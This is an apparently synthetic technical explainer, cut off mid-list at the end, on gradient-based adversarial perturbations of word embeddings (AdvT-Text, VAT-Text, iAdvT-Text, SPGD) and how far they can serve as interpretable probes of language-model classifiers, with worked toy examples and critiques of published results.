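# Learned and constrained adversarial perturbations as probes of language models

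## Word vectors, gradients and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input that an optimiser chooses to raise the model's error. Researchers first studied such perturbations in image recognition, where this work raised questions about security and about how neural networks generalise. In language models, perturbations can also serve as probes. A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, so an optimiser can search for a change to those numbers that alters the model's answer, or for the largest change that leaves the answer the same. The result depends on what the model computes from the words, so people who can interpret it can learn something about what the model encodes. An unrestricted search rarely gives an interpretable result, so researchers restrict the perturbation's direction, size or distribution.

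### From words to hidden states

A model that labels film reviews positive or negative starts processing the sentence "the film was good" by looking up each word in a table with one row per vocabulary item. Each row is a vector, called the word's embedding, that represents the word at the model's input. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) used 256 numbers per word for film reviews and 512 for its other datasets. Training sets these numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Words with similar vectors can still differ in meaning. In the paper's baseline model, "bad" was the third nearest neighbour of "good", because both adjectives modify the same nouns.

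The model computes hidden states, the vectors at its intermediate layers, from the embeddings. An LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word, computes each hidden state from the current embedding and the previous hidden state, so its state after "good" depends on all four words. A Transformer, the architecture behind BERT and most later language models, computes one vector per token at every layer, using information from the other tokens. A last step turns the final hidden state or states into label probabilities.

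The loss measures how wrong those probabilities are. For classification it is usually −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.13 when p is 0.88 and 0.97 when p is 0.38. The gradient of the loss with respect to an embedding is a vector of slopes, one for each number in the embedding, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes the gradient in a single backward pass. A norm measures the size of a vector. The L2 norm, written ‖r‖₂, is the vector's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The max norm is the largest absolute value among its entries.

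### The worst change within a limit

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change r, by L2 norm, that made an image classifier output a chosen wrong label. Most later work turns the problem round, fixing the size and maximising the loss:

r_adv = the r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε that maximises ℓ(x + r, y)

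Here x is the input, y the correct label, ℓ the loss and ε (epsilon) the size limit. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large neural network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, therefore replaced the loss with its straight-line approximation around x:

ℓ(x + r, y) ≈ ℓ(x, y) + g·r, where g is the gradient of ℓ at x

The first term does not depend on r, so only the dot product g·r matters. It equals ‖g‖₂‖r‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is therefore largest when r points along g and uses up the whole size limit:

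r = εg/‖g‖₂

The predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₂. Goodfellow and colleagues limited the max norm instead. The same reasoning gives r = ε·sign(g), which moves every entry by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

In a toy version of the film review, "the film was" is fixed, the embedding of "good" has only two numbers, (1, 0.25), and the model's score for "positive" is three times the first number minus four times the second. The score is 2, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.88. The gradient of the loss points along (−0.6, 0.8), so with ε = 0.5 the perturbation is (−0.3, 0.4). This lowers the score to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38, and the model now classifies the review as negative. The straight-line approximation gives the right direction here, but it predicts a loss of 0.42 when the true loss is 0.97. A perturbation of the same length along (0.4,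 0.3) does not change the score.

In a real model, the gap between a chosen direction and a random one is much wider. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why with a linear model. If it has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by at most ε can shift the output by εmn, which grows with n, while random changes mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen the effect on handwritten digits. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

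Where the loss curves sharply, one step along the gradient can miss the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes the common remedy, which is to take many small steps, clipping the perturbed input to within ε of the original and recomputing the gradient after each one.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of pixels

Words are discrete, so they can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can. Miyato and colleagues therefore perturbed the word embeddings instead. They joined the embeddings of a text into one long vector s, computed the gradient g of the loss with respect to s, and added εg/‖g‖₂ to s. (Their published formula has a minus sign because their g is the gradient of log p, which falls as the loss rises.) A single ε sets the size of the perturbation for the whole text, so the words with the steepest gradients receive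 most of the change. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues named the method AdvT-Text in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018).

Miyato and colleagues perturbed word embeddings to train better classifiers. At each training step they computed the perturbation against the current model and added the loss on the perturbed text to the ordinary loss. They also normalized the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance, since a model could otherwise make any perturbation of size ε negligible by learning very long embeddings. Embedding length matters for probing too, because an ε of 5 may be a large or small perturbation depending on how long the vectors are.

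On IMDB film reviews, the baseline misclassified 7.39% of the test set. Training with random noise on the labelled reviews lowered this to 7.20%, and AdvT-Text lowered it to 6.21%. AdvT-Text also changed the embeddings: "bad" dropped from third to 19th among the neighbours of "good", and the cosine distance between the two words grew from 0.361 to 0.463, compared with 0.377 under random noise. These changes are evidence of how training altered the weights, but they do not show that anyone could read the perturbations themselves.

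AdvT-Text needs the correct label. The label-free variant, VAT-Text, compares the model's output before and after the change by means of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same labels,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(k) log [p(k)/q(k)]

The sum runs over the labels k. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. VAT-Text looks for the r within the size limit that maximises the divergence between the predictions for s and s + r. In the toy example, the move from 0.88 to 0.38 gives a divergence of 0.55.

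The one-step formula can't be applied directly here because the divergence has its minimum at r = 0, so its gradient there is zero. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, used the curvature instead. Near r = 0 the divergence is roughly ½rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives, and the perturbation of length ε that maximises it points in the direction of greatest curvature (the leading eigenvector of H). To approximate this perturbation, they took a tiny step in a random direction, computed the gradient there and rescaled it to length ε. One round of this was enough on their image benchmarks, and VAT-Text uses the same method.

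This approximation gives r and −r the same divergence because the curvature is the same in both directions. Their true divergences can differ. In the toy example, (−0.3, 0.4) makes the review negative, with a true divergence of 0.55, while (0.3, −0.4) makes it more strongly positive, with a true divergence of 0.18. The random starting direction determines which of the two the method returns, so the sign of a one-step VAT-Text perturbation is weak evidence for any interpretation.

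### Why nobody can read the result

Each word is a single point in the embedding space, and a gradient step from one almost always ends at a point that corresponds to no word. Miyato and colleagues acknowledged this and therefore did not present the method as a defence against attackers, who can type only words. Barham and Feizi (2019) noted in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* that an analyst also cannot tell what such a perturbation did to the sentence, diagnose why the classifier failed, or check whether the change reversed the true label.

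Sato and colleagues tried to fix this for AdvT-Text by looking up the word whose direction was closest to the perturbation, as measured by cosine similarity. In a sentence where a learner of English had written "practise" instead of "play", the lookup replaced "practise" with "UNFORTUNETELY". In a film review, it replaced the end-of-sentence marker with "Analyze".

A lookup of this kind always returns a word, even for a meaningless perturbation, so the nearest word is not very informative without its similarity score. Barham and Feizi used a vocabulary of 87,008 words. If the directions from one word to all the others were independent and random in 256 dimensions, the best match for a meaningless perturbation would still have a cosine similarity of a little under 0.3, an angle of more than 70 degrees. Real embeddings cluster, so this figure is only a rough guide.

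### Bits and probe classifiers

Some of the later methods use three quantities from information theory to measure how much information about the input remains in a hidden state. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the model receives "the film was good" or "the film was bad", and let X be the last word. The entropy of X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures the uncertainty about which word it is, and here it equals one bit.

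The conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains when an observer sees only a hidden state Z. It is the information about the input that Z discards. The mutual information I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that Z removes. If Z differs clearly between the two sentences, the conditional entropy is zero and the mutual information is one bit. If the layer maps both sentences to the same vector, the conditional entropy is one bit and the mutual information is zero. If Z reveals the word but noise swaps the two readings 11% of the time, each quantity is about half a bit.

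A deterministic network usually gives two different sentences at least slightly different hidden states. By the strict definition, it has then discarded no information, even if the difference is too small to affect any later layer. A useful measurement therefore has to include noise or a tolerance for small differences.

A more direct method is to freeze the model, collect its hidden states for many sentences and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them, such as whether the subject is singular ("the film was") or plural ("the films were"). Szegedy and colleagues did a simple version of this in vision, training a car detector on a network's last-layer features without adjusting the network itself. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the hidden states carry information about the property. A stronger probe might succeed where this one fails, so the probe's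 accuracy gives only a lower bound on that information.

Success does not show that the model uses the property either. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an invertible network, which preserves all information about its input, and trained it to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. Its decision used only some of its output variables, and they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. They then trained a second classifier on the unused variables, and it did not make this error, so the network's output contained information that its own decision did not use.

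### Sensitivity and invariance

That experiment differs in kind from the search for a damaging gradient step. Sensitivity studies look for the smallest change that alters a model's output, while invariance studies look for the largest change that leaves it the same. Neither measurement predicts the other, even for the same model. In the toy review, the embedding of "good" has to move only 0.4 along the gradient to reach the point where the label flips, but it can move any distance along (0.4, 0.3) without changing the output.

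The term "adversarial" strictly fits the sensitivity search but only loosely fits the invariance search, under the definitions in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). A sensitivity adversarial example is an input within ε of the original that changes the model's output, on the assumption that the true label stays the same. An invariance adversarial example leaves the output unchanged although the true label has changed, and the definition excludes inputs that people could not label. The model therefore makes no error when its output stays the same under a change that should not affect it. A perturbed embedding that matches no word arguably has no true label. When researchers search for the largest change to a hidden state that leaves the output the same, most of what they find is not a model error.

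Tramèr and colleagues also showed that a perturbation can stay within a size limit and still change what an input means. They took a digit classifier that was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They then made changes within that limit that were meant to make people see a different digit. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original answer even for images whose digit had changed. Word embeddings can have the same problem, because the vectors for "good" and "bad" can lie close together.

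A perturbation that maximises the loss can also reveal little about a model's inner layers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, perturbed BERT's embeddings and measured the loss and the similarity between its final hidden states before and after. On sentiment analysis and textual inference, the hidden states changed a good deal. On HellaSWAG, a test of commonsense reasoning, the perturbations raised the loss more than random ones did but changed the hidden states no more, so they mostly affected the small classifier on top of BERT.

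Methods that try to make perturbations informative restrict their direction, size or distribution. A direction restriction requires the optimiser to build each perturbation from directions that point to the embeddings of real words, and some methods also let it change only a few words in a text. A size restriction caps the norm of the perturbation, or of the coefficients that build it, at ε. A distribution restriction replaces the single vector with random noise, which the optimiser widens separately for each word as long as a chosen hidden state stays nearly unchanged.

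## Restricting the direction to real words

Sato and colleagues restricted the perturbation's direction in a method they called iAdvT-Text, where the "i" stands for "interpretable". The optimiser weights each direction from a word to other words, and a large weight on the direction from "better" to "worse" can be read as a suggested replacement of "better" with "worse". They published the method in 2018, a few months before BERT appeared, and tested it on LSTMs.

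### Directions and weights

Take a word with embedding w, and another word k with embedding w_k. The direction from the first to the second is the unit vector

d_k = (w_k − w)/‖w_k − w‖₂

Dividing by the distance gives every direction a length of one, so near and distant words count equally. The perturbation is a weighted sum of these directions:

r(α) = Σ α_k d_k

The optimiser now searches for the weights α that maximise the loss, subject to ‖α‖₂ ≤ ε. As in AdvT-Text, a single ε covers all the words in the text together. Sato and colleagues again replaced the exact search with one gradient step:

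α = εg_α/‖g_α‖₂, where g_α is the gradient of the loss with respect to α

The gradient of the loss with respect to α_k is d_k·g, where g is the gradient with respect to the embedding, because a small increase in α_k moves the embedding by the same amount along d_k. Each weight is therefore proportional to the slope of the loss in the direction of its word.

A two-dimensional example shows what comes out. Suppose the word is "better", the gradient g is (2, 0), the direction to "bigger" is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction to "worse" is (1, 0). The slopes are 1.2 towards "bigger" and 2 towards "worse". The vector (1.2, 2) has a length of 2.33, so with ε = 1 the weights are about 0.51 and 0.86. The perturbation is

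r = 0.51 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.86 × (1, 0) ≈ (1.17, 0.41)

Its length is 1.24, although ε is 1. This is because ε limits the size of the weights, and the length of r also depends on the angles between the directions. With ten directions that nearly coincide, r can be up to √10 (about 3.2) times as long as ε. It can also be much shorter than ε. If the two directions were (0.96, 0.28) and (−0.96, 0.28) and the gradient were (0, 1), r would have a length of only 0.40, because the horizontal parts cancel. Sato and colleagues set ε to 15 for iAdvT-Text and to 5 for AdvT-Text, but these values are not comparable.

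The general formula makes the method's behaviour clearer. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the directions d_k. Then g_α = Dᵀg and r = Dα, which gives

r = εDDᵀg/‖Dᵀg‖₂

iAdvT-Text reweights the ordinary gradient by multiplying it by DDᵀ, which strengthens the parts that lie along directions shared by several neighbours and removes any part perpendicular to all of them. In the example, this turns (2, 0) into (2.72, 0.96), which tilts the perturbation by 19 degrees towards "bigger", even though "worse" lies exactly along the gradient. A method that chose a single word would have chosen "worse" and returned (1, 0). A limit on r itself would also have given (1, 0), because combinations of these two directions reach every point in the plane.

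The perturbed vector is thus a blend. It usually ends up at a point that matches no word, just as in AdvT-Text.

### Reading the weights

To turn the blend into text, Sato and colleagues took the word with the largest weight. This can mislead because weights can be negative. A weight is negative when moving towards that neighbour would lower the loss, and its term then moves the embedding away from the neighbour. In a positive review, the direction from "good" to "great" would probably get a negative weight. Moving away from "great" might even be the largest part of the perturbation, but picking the word with the largest weight would miss it. If all the weights are negative, the perturbation moves away from every candidate, but this method still returns a word. Sato and colleagues do not discuss this case.

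The label-free version, iVAT-Text, makes the sign of a weight harder to interpret. It applies the one-step approximation of VAT-Text to the weights, so reversing the random starting direction flips the sign of every weight. The word with the most negative weight then has the largest, so the same model and sentence can yield "towards *worse*" on one run and "away from *worse*" on the next.

On the same model and sentence, the lookups for iAdvT-Text and AdvT-Text rank words identically. Every d_k has length one, so d_k·g is largest for the word whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to the gradient, and the AdvT-Text perturbation points along the gradient. The lookups differ in their candidates, which are the whole vocabulary for AdvT-Text and a shortlist of ten words for iAdvT-Text. The two classifiers in the published comparison were also trained differently, so their rankings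 do not match exactly. Still, the shortlist is probably the main reason one lookup returned "UNFORTUNETELY" for "practise" and the other returned "play".

### Why ten neighbours matter

The shortlist began as a way to save computation. The 87,008-word vocabulary that Barham and Feizi used would give about 7.6 billion directions between all pairs of words. Sato and colleagues kept only the ten nearest neighbours of each word and set all other weights to zero, reasoning that distant words are nearly unrelated to the original. They found the neighbours again at each training iteration because the embeddings kept changing.

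Almost all of the restriction comes from this shortcut. A vocabulary has far more words than an embedding has dimensions, so the directions from one word to all the others normally span the whole embedding space. Without the shortcut, requiring perturbations to be built from directions to real words would therefore exclude nothing. DDᵀ would still reweight the gradient, but not usefully. From any one word, most of the vocabulary lies on the same side, towards its centre, so the reweighting would favour moves towards or away from that centre, which don't resemble word substitutions. If the embeddings were independent random vectors in 256 dimensions, it would amplify that part of the gradient about 250 times more than any other.

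The perturbation has to lie in the span of the ten neighbours, which has at most ten dimensions in a space of 256. If the gradient had no particular relation to the neighbours, the best direction in that span would have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with the gradient. On the straight-line approximation, a perturbation in that direction would raise the loss only about a fifth as much as an unrestricted one of the same length. This may be one reason iAdvT-Text used a larger ε.

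The shortlist also determines most of what a reader sees. Picking one word from a vocabulary of 87,008 takes 16.4 bits, and picking one from a shortlist of ten takes 3.3. By narrowing the vocabulary to the shortlist, the embedding space supplies about 13 bits of each reading, and the gradient supplies at most 3.3. The two sources are not fully independent, because training the classifier also changes the embeddings. Sato and colleagues started with the embeddings of a pretrained language model and kept training them, so the neighbour lists reflect both stages.

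A perturbation that points toward a word usually stops well short of it. If Sato and colleagues normalized their embeddings to unit variance, as AdvT-Text does, a typical embedding of 256 numbers has a length of about 16. The cosine distance of 0.361 between "good" and "bad" in the AdvT-Text baseline then corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 14. If an ε of 15 were spread evenly over a 200-word review, each word's weights would have a norm of about 1.1, and its perturbation could be at most 3.4 long, a quarter of the distance from "good" to "bad". This is only a rough estimate, because words with steeper gradients get a larger share of ε.

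Some recent work on transformers uses much smaller perturbations. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002 per entry in BERT-tiny, a very small BERT model. The median token in that model is 0.106 from its nearest neighbour in the max norm, so the perturbations cover only 1–2% of that distance. Translating such a small perturbation into a substitution assumes that the loss keeps rising along the rest of the line to the new token, which the gradient does not guarantee.

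### Error rates

Sato and colleagues expected the restriction to reduce accuracy because it leaves the optimiser so few directions. They tested it on five classification datasets: IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews), Elec (electronics reviews), RCV1 (news articles) and DBpedia (encyclopedia entries). They also tested it on marking ungrammatical words in essays by learners of English. All the methods used the same code base and LSTM models. The table gives error rates in per cent, where lower is better, except in the last row, which gives F0.5. This score weights precision more heavily than recall, and higher is better.

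| Dataset (test items) | Baseline | AdvT-Text | iAdvT-Text | VAT-Text | iVAT-Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (25,000) | 7.05 | 6.12 | 6.08 | 5.69 | 5.66 |
| Elec (25,000) | 6.24 | 5.94 | 5.58 | 5.66 | 5.18 |
| RCV1 (49,838) | 12.01 | 10.93 | 10.07 | 11.80 | 11.68 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (1,066) | 17.36 | 15.84 | 14.24 | 14.26 | 14.12 |
| DBpedia (70,000) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Grammatical errors, F0.5 (2,720) | 39.21 | 42.28 | 42.26 | 41.81 | 41.88 |

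On IMDB, iAdvT-Text misclassifies ten fewer reviews than AdvT-Text out of 25,000. The sampling error of a single error rate at that level is about 0.15 percentage points, nearly four times the difference. Implementation details affect the results more than the choice between the two methods. A public re-implementation of Miyato and colleagues' method, with a pretrained model hosted on Sato's website, gives error rates of 6.62% for the baseline and 6.35% for AdvT-Text, which reduces the gain from AdvT-Text from 0.93 points to 0.27.

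The apparently large gain over AdvT-Text on Rotten Tomatoes is only 17 reviews, which is also within sampling error. The gain of 90 reviews on Elec is suggestive. On RCV1 the gain is about 430 articles, too many for sampling error to explain, although Sato and colleagues warn that their baselines for RCV1 and DBpedia were somewhat weak because they lacked the resources to pretrain large language models for them. On DBpedia, iAdvT-Text did worse than the baseline by about 35 entries out of 70,000, which could also be chance with error rates this low. Sato and colleagues report one figure per method and no spread over repeated training runs. The restriction evidently did little harm to the classifiers, and the evidence that it improved them comes mostly from RCV1 and Elec.

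The random comparisons on IMDB are more informative for probing. Training with a random unit vector as the perturbation gave an error of 6.74%. Pointing the perturbation toward a word chosen at random from the ten nearest neighbours gave 6.69%. Using real words as targets therefore reduced the error by 0.05 points on its own, or about 12 reviews, and most of the gain from iAdvT-Text depended on the gradient.

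Sato and colleagues also used the gradient to select the single best direction. This gave an error of 6.64%, far closer to the random versions than to the full blend's 6.08%. When they added unlabelled reviews, the single best direction gave 6.30%, worse than random neighbours at 6.08%, while iVAT-Text reached 5.66%. This is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret the perturbations, because the single direction is the part a person can read as a substitution, and by itself it produced little of the benefit. The comparison is imperfect, since they do not state how they matched the sizes of these perturbations, and the error rate after training does not measure readability. But it gives no support to the idea that the named word accounts for what the perturbation does.

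### What the word pairs show

The main evidence for readability is a few examples. In a positive film review, the largest weight at "better" was on the direction to "worse". In the learner's sentence with "practise", the largest weight was on the direction to "play", the right correction.

"Worse" could appear only because it was among the ten nearest neighbours of "better" in the embedding space, where opposites are often close together. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025) lists "embarrassed", "proud", "shame" and "afraid" as the closest tokens to "ashamed" in the input embeddings of a BERT model fine-tuned on IMDB, and no gradient was used to make that list. In the "better" example, the classifier contributed the ranking. "Worse" had the steepest slope of the ten candidates, so the classifier had learned, at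 least locally, that this direction counts against a positive label, as one would hope. However, a random draw from the same shortlist would have produced "worse" one time in ten, so one example selected for display is weak evidence that the method regularly finds such relations.

The "practise" example is more interesting because the classifier was trained only to detect errors, not to correct them. The true label marks "practise" as an error, so the perturbation has to make the word look correct to raise the loss. The direction to the proper correction did this better than the other nine, which suggests that the classifier encodes something about which verb fits the context.

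Both perturbations point toward words that would change the true label. A review that calls a film worse is less positive, and a sentence with "play" no longer contains the error. The classifier would be right to change its answer after such a substitution, and the altered text would not be a sensitivity adversarial example under the definitions of Tramèr and colleagues. This is not a defect in a probe, but it does mean that the most readable perturbations often reveal no mistake.

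Sato and colleagues took the largest perturbation in a text and replaced the word there with the word that best matched the perturbation, to find real mistakes. This tests the full substitution, so the distance to the neighbour no longer matters. Changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" switched one review's label from negative to positive, and changing "of this film" to "from THIS film" switched another's from positive to negative. In the grammar task, the classifier flagged a learner's "having choose", which should have been "having chosen", but accepted "having choosing". It also flagged "satisfied about it" but accepted "satisfied more it".

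In these examples, each classifier's answer depended on a word that should have made no difference, but this doesn't show that the sentiment classifier treats "that" as a positive word. The review with "this sorry movie" also praises another film's plot, actors and effects at length, so the classifier's original score may have been close to the threshold between negative and positive, where many small changes could have flipped the label. The paper doesn't report the original probability or the effect of the other nine neighbours of "this", either of which would help to settle the question.

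Sato and colleagues also do not report how many texts they tried, how many reconstructions changed the prediction, or how often independent readers found the named word sensible. They say that AdvT-Text and VAT-Text hardly ever produce such effective adversarial texts, but they give no count for this either. A comparison with random words from the same shortlist would have been easy to run and would show how much the gradient adds. As it stands, the evidence shows that readable and effective substitutions exist for some texts.

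### Later uses on transformers

The method does not require an LSTM. BERT also looks up a vector for each token, so one can compute directions between tokens and take the gradient with respect to their weights. BERT's first layer receives the sum of a token embedding, a position embedding and a segment embedding, but the position and segment embeddings cancel when one token replaces another in the same place. A bigger difficulty is that BERT splits rare words into pieces, so replacing one piece may not turn the word into another real word.

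Work on transformers mostly dropped or changed the restriction on directions. *Gradient-Based Adversarial Training on Transformer Networks for Detecting Check-Worthy Factual Claims* (2020) presents itself as the first implementation of gradient-based adversarial training on transformers. It follows AdvT-Text, adding a perturbation to BERT's embeddings without restricting it to word directions, to reduce overfitting on small datasets. A code repository, *bert adv embed*, lists iAdvT-Text among its sources and projects perturbed BERT embeddings back to text for IMDB reviews. According to its documentation, the perturbation usually targets the words that carry the sentiment, so it may change a sentence's meaning, as in the earlier example of "better" becoming "worse".

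Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, made the most direct repair. They objected that earlier methods, including iAdvT-Text, still searched a ball of fixed radius, which fits the actual positions of the substitute words poorly. (In iAdvT-Text the ball is in the space of weights. In embedding space it becomes an ellipsoid within the span of the ten directions.) Their own method builds the new vector as a weighted average of the embeddings of the permitted substitutes:

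v̂ = Σ w_j v_j, with w_j ≥ 0 and Σ w_j = 1

Here v_j is the embedding of the j-th substitute, and the original word is also on the list. The weights cannot be negative, so the vector cannot move away from a word, and they sum to one, so it cannot overshoot. A further term penalises the entropy of the weights, which pushes the optimiser towards a single substitute. Dong and colleagues plotted 300 perturbed versions of the word "actually" and found that, with this penalty, the vectors lay close to real substitutes. Adding the penalty during training also raised a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB under a word-substitution attack from 61.6% to 75.7%.

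They also drew the substitutes from an existing list of words with similar meanings rather than from the nearest embeddings. Such a list should exclude most pairs like "better" and "worse", so a changed prediction is much more likely to be a genuine error. However, a probe that uses the list can no longer show whether the model confuses opposites, because the optimiser cannot select them.

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to BERT. On IMDB, accuracy under attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.2% to 77.5%. They measured robustness and, apart from the plot, did not examine whether people could learn anything from the perturbations. This focus on robustness is typical of how the field received the idea. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) classifies iAdvT-Text as a defence, under "perturbation direction control",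 although Sato and colleagues named its usefulness for visualising perturbations as their main claim.

Training a pretrained transformer on perturbations also complicates their use as probes. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, measured how far the weights moved from their pretrained values during adversarial fine-tuning on IMDB. The distance grew throughout training and was larger when they emphasized robustness more. Perturbations computed on such a model reflect its changed weights. To study what a model learned in pretraining, a researcher would have to compute the perturbations with the pretrained weights frozen. iAdvT-Text permits this because finding α requires only a gradient.

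*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses perturbations for a different purpose on a larger model. It fine-tunes Llama 3.2 3B on six tasks in sequence and aims to stop later tasks from erasing earlier ones. One perturbation raises the loss within an ordinary L2 limit. Another moves the embeddings of the current text so that the model's average final hidden state becomes more similar to the average for the previous task. Because this target is a hidden state and not a word, the optimiser may choose any direction at the input. People can therefore describe the perturbation's purpose but can't read the perturbation as text. Compared with plain sequential training, the full method raised average performance from 55.21 to 56.64 and cut forgetting from 3.42 to 1.50 points.

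## Changing few words and reading the result as text

iAdvT-Text adds a blend of directions to every word, so a film review of average length comes back with more than 200 suggested replacements. Barham and Feizi wanted a shorter and clearer result. Their method, sparse projected gradient descent (SPGD), moves each word along the direction to a single neighbour and leaves most of the words alone.

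### Sparse projected gradient descent

SPGD starts from the ordinary AdvT-Text perturbation, which gives the i-th word a raw change r_i. The method allows several gradient steps, but the published classifier used one. For each word, SPGD compares r_i with the unit directions to the 15 nearest neighbours, picks the direction u with the highest cosine similarity, and keeps only the part of r_i that lies along it:

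r̂_i = (r_i·u)u

It then ranks the words by the norm of r_i and sets the perturbation to zero for all but the highest-ranked words. A sparsity coefficient σ, set to 0.75, controls how many words lose their perturbation.

In the earlier example, "the film was good" with ε = 1, the raw perturbations of the four words might have lengths of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. SPGD keeps only the one for "good", which is (−0.54, 0.72). If "good" has two neighbours, "great" in the direction (0.8, −0.6) and "bad" in the direction (0, 1), then "bad" is the better match, and projecting onto its direction gives (0, 0.72). This lowers the toy classifier's score from 2 to −0.88, so it now classifies the review as negative. The whole perturbation can be read as "good" moving towards "bad".

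The projection shortens the perturbation. By the same rough estimate as for iAdvT-Text, the best of 15 single directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.11 with an unrelated gradient, so the projection would remove almost nine-tenths of the perturbation's length. This may be why Barham and Feizi set ε to 25, compared with 5 for AdvT-Text.

Barham and Feizi criticise iAdvT-Text for letting words move away from their neighbours, but their own formula also allows this when moving a word towards any of its neighbours would lower the loss.

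The published description of SPGD is inconsistent about how many perturbations to remove, which matters to anyone reimplementing the method. In the prose, SPGD removes the smallest (1 − σ)N of N perturbations, which is a quarter of them at σ = 0.75. In the printed algorithm, it keeps (1 − σ)N and removes the rest. The algorithm is probably right, because the results table describes the setting as "75% sparsity". For a test review of average length (236 words), the prose version would change 177 words. The algorithm changes 59, which is still a lot for a method meant to change only a few.

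The algorithm divides each word's gradient by that word's own norm, so every raw perturbation has length ε. No perturbation is the largest, so the choice of words depends on how the code breaks ties. The equation for AdvT-Text earlier in the paper divides by the norm of the whole text's gradient, which keeps the differences between words that the selection needs. The algorithm also lacks that equation's minus sign, so as printed it would make the classifier more confident in the correct label. These are probably errors in the write-up rather than in the code.

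### Perplexity as a check on realism

Barham and Feizi judged the perturbed reviews by their perplexity under a language model that they had trained on film reviews. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log p), where p is the probability the model gives to each word in turn

A perplexity of 118 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 118 words. The table also gives the test error of classifiers trained with each method, all starting from the same pretrained language model.

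| Perturbation | Perplexity | Increase | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117.93 | – | 7.31 |
| AdvT-Text | 122.53 | 4.60 | 6.42 |
| iAdvT-Text | 123.86 | 5.93 | 6.42 |
| SPGD | 119.02 | 1.09 | 6.46 |

SPGD increases perplexity by 24% of the amount that AdvT-Text does, and at σ = 0.75 it perturbs 25% of the words. The increase per perturbed word is therefore about the same, so perturbing fewer words could by itself explain the improvement. Running AdvT-Text with three-quarters of its perturbations removed, but without the projection, would show whether the choice of direction contributes anything, but Barham and Feizi do not report such a run.

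It is also unclear what the language model scored. AdvT-Text perturbs every word, and replacing every word in a review with a neighbour would surely raise perplexity by more than 4%. The perplexity figures therefore probably come from feeding the perturbed vectors to the language model. If so, they measure how much the perturbation disturbs another network, not whether a person can read the result.

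Perplexity is a weak guide to readability, even for strings of real words. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for short strings of words that make DistilGPT2, a small language model, classify film reviews correctly. The best five-word string, "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", gave 81% accuracy. Adding a small reward for low perplexity changed the result to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", and accuracy fell to 71%. When they rewarded only low perplexity, the 15-word result was "Options" followed by "Info" over and over, and accuracy was no better than chance. Repetition is easy to predict, so an optimiser can lower perplexity without making the text understandable to a person.

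The error rates show that SPGD does little harm to training. Its error rate is 0.04 points higher than the other methods', or ten reviews out of 25,000, and each figure is the best of at least five runs. Barham and Feizi suggest that more realistic adversarial examples regularise better, because higher sparsity gave better accuracy in their tuning. Their main comparison doesn't support this, since SPGD had by far the lowest perplexity but came last of the three methods, by a negligible margin.

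### Moving towards a word and replacing it

To turn a perturbed review into text, Barham and Feizi replace each perturbed word with the neighbour it moved towards. They also note that, with the best settings for all three methods, the perturbed vectors tend to stay closer to the original word than to any other. A vector moving in a straight line from one word to another is closer to the first until it passes the halfway point. In the toy example, if "bad" is at a distance of 2 from "good", the perturbed vector has moved a distance of 0.72 towards "bad", so its nearest word is still "good" even though the classifier has changed its answer.

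In real embeddings, the perturbation falls even further short of the halfway point between words. "Good" and "bad" are about 14 apart, so the halfway point is 7 away. An ε of 25 spread evenly over 236 words gives each word a raw perturbation of only 1.6, which the projection then shortens.

"Good moved towards bad" therefore describes only the slope of the loss near "good". That replacing "good" with "bad" raises the loss is a prediction, and one that is easy to check:

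1. Compute the perturbation and record the word it names, along with the predicted effect, such as a higher loss or a changed label.
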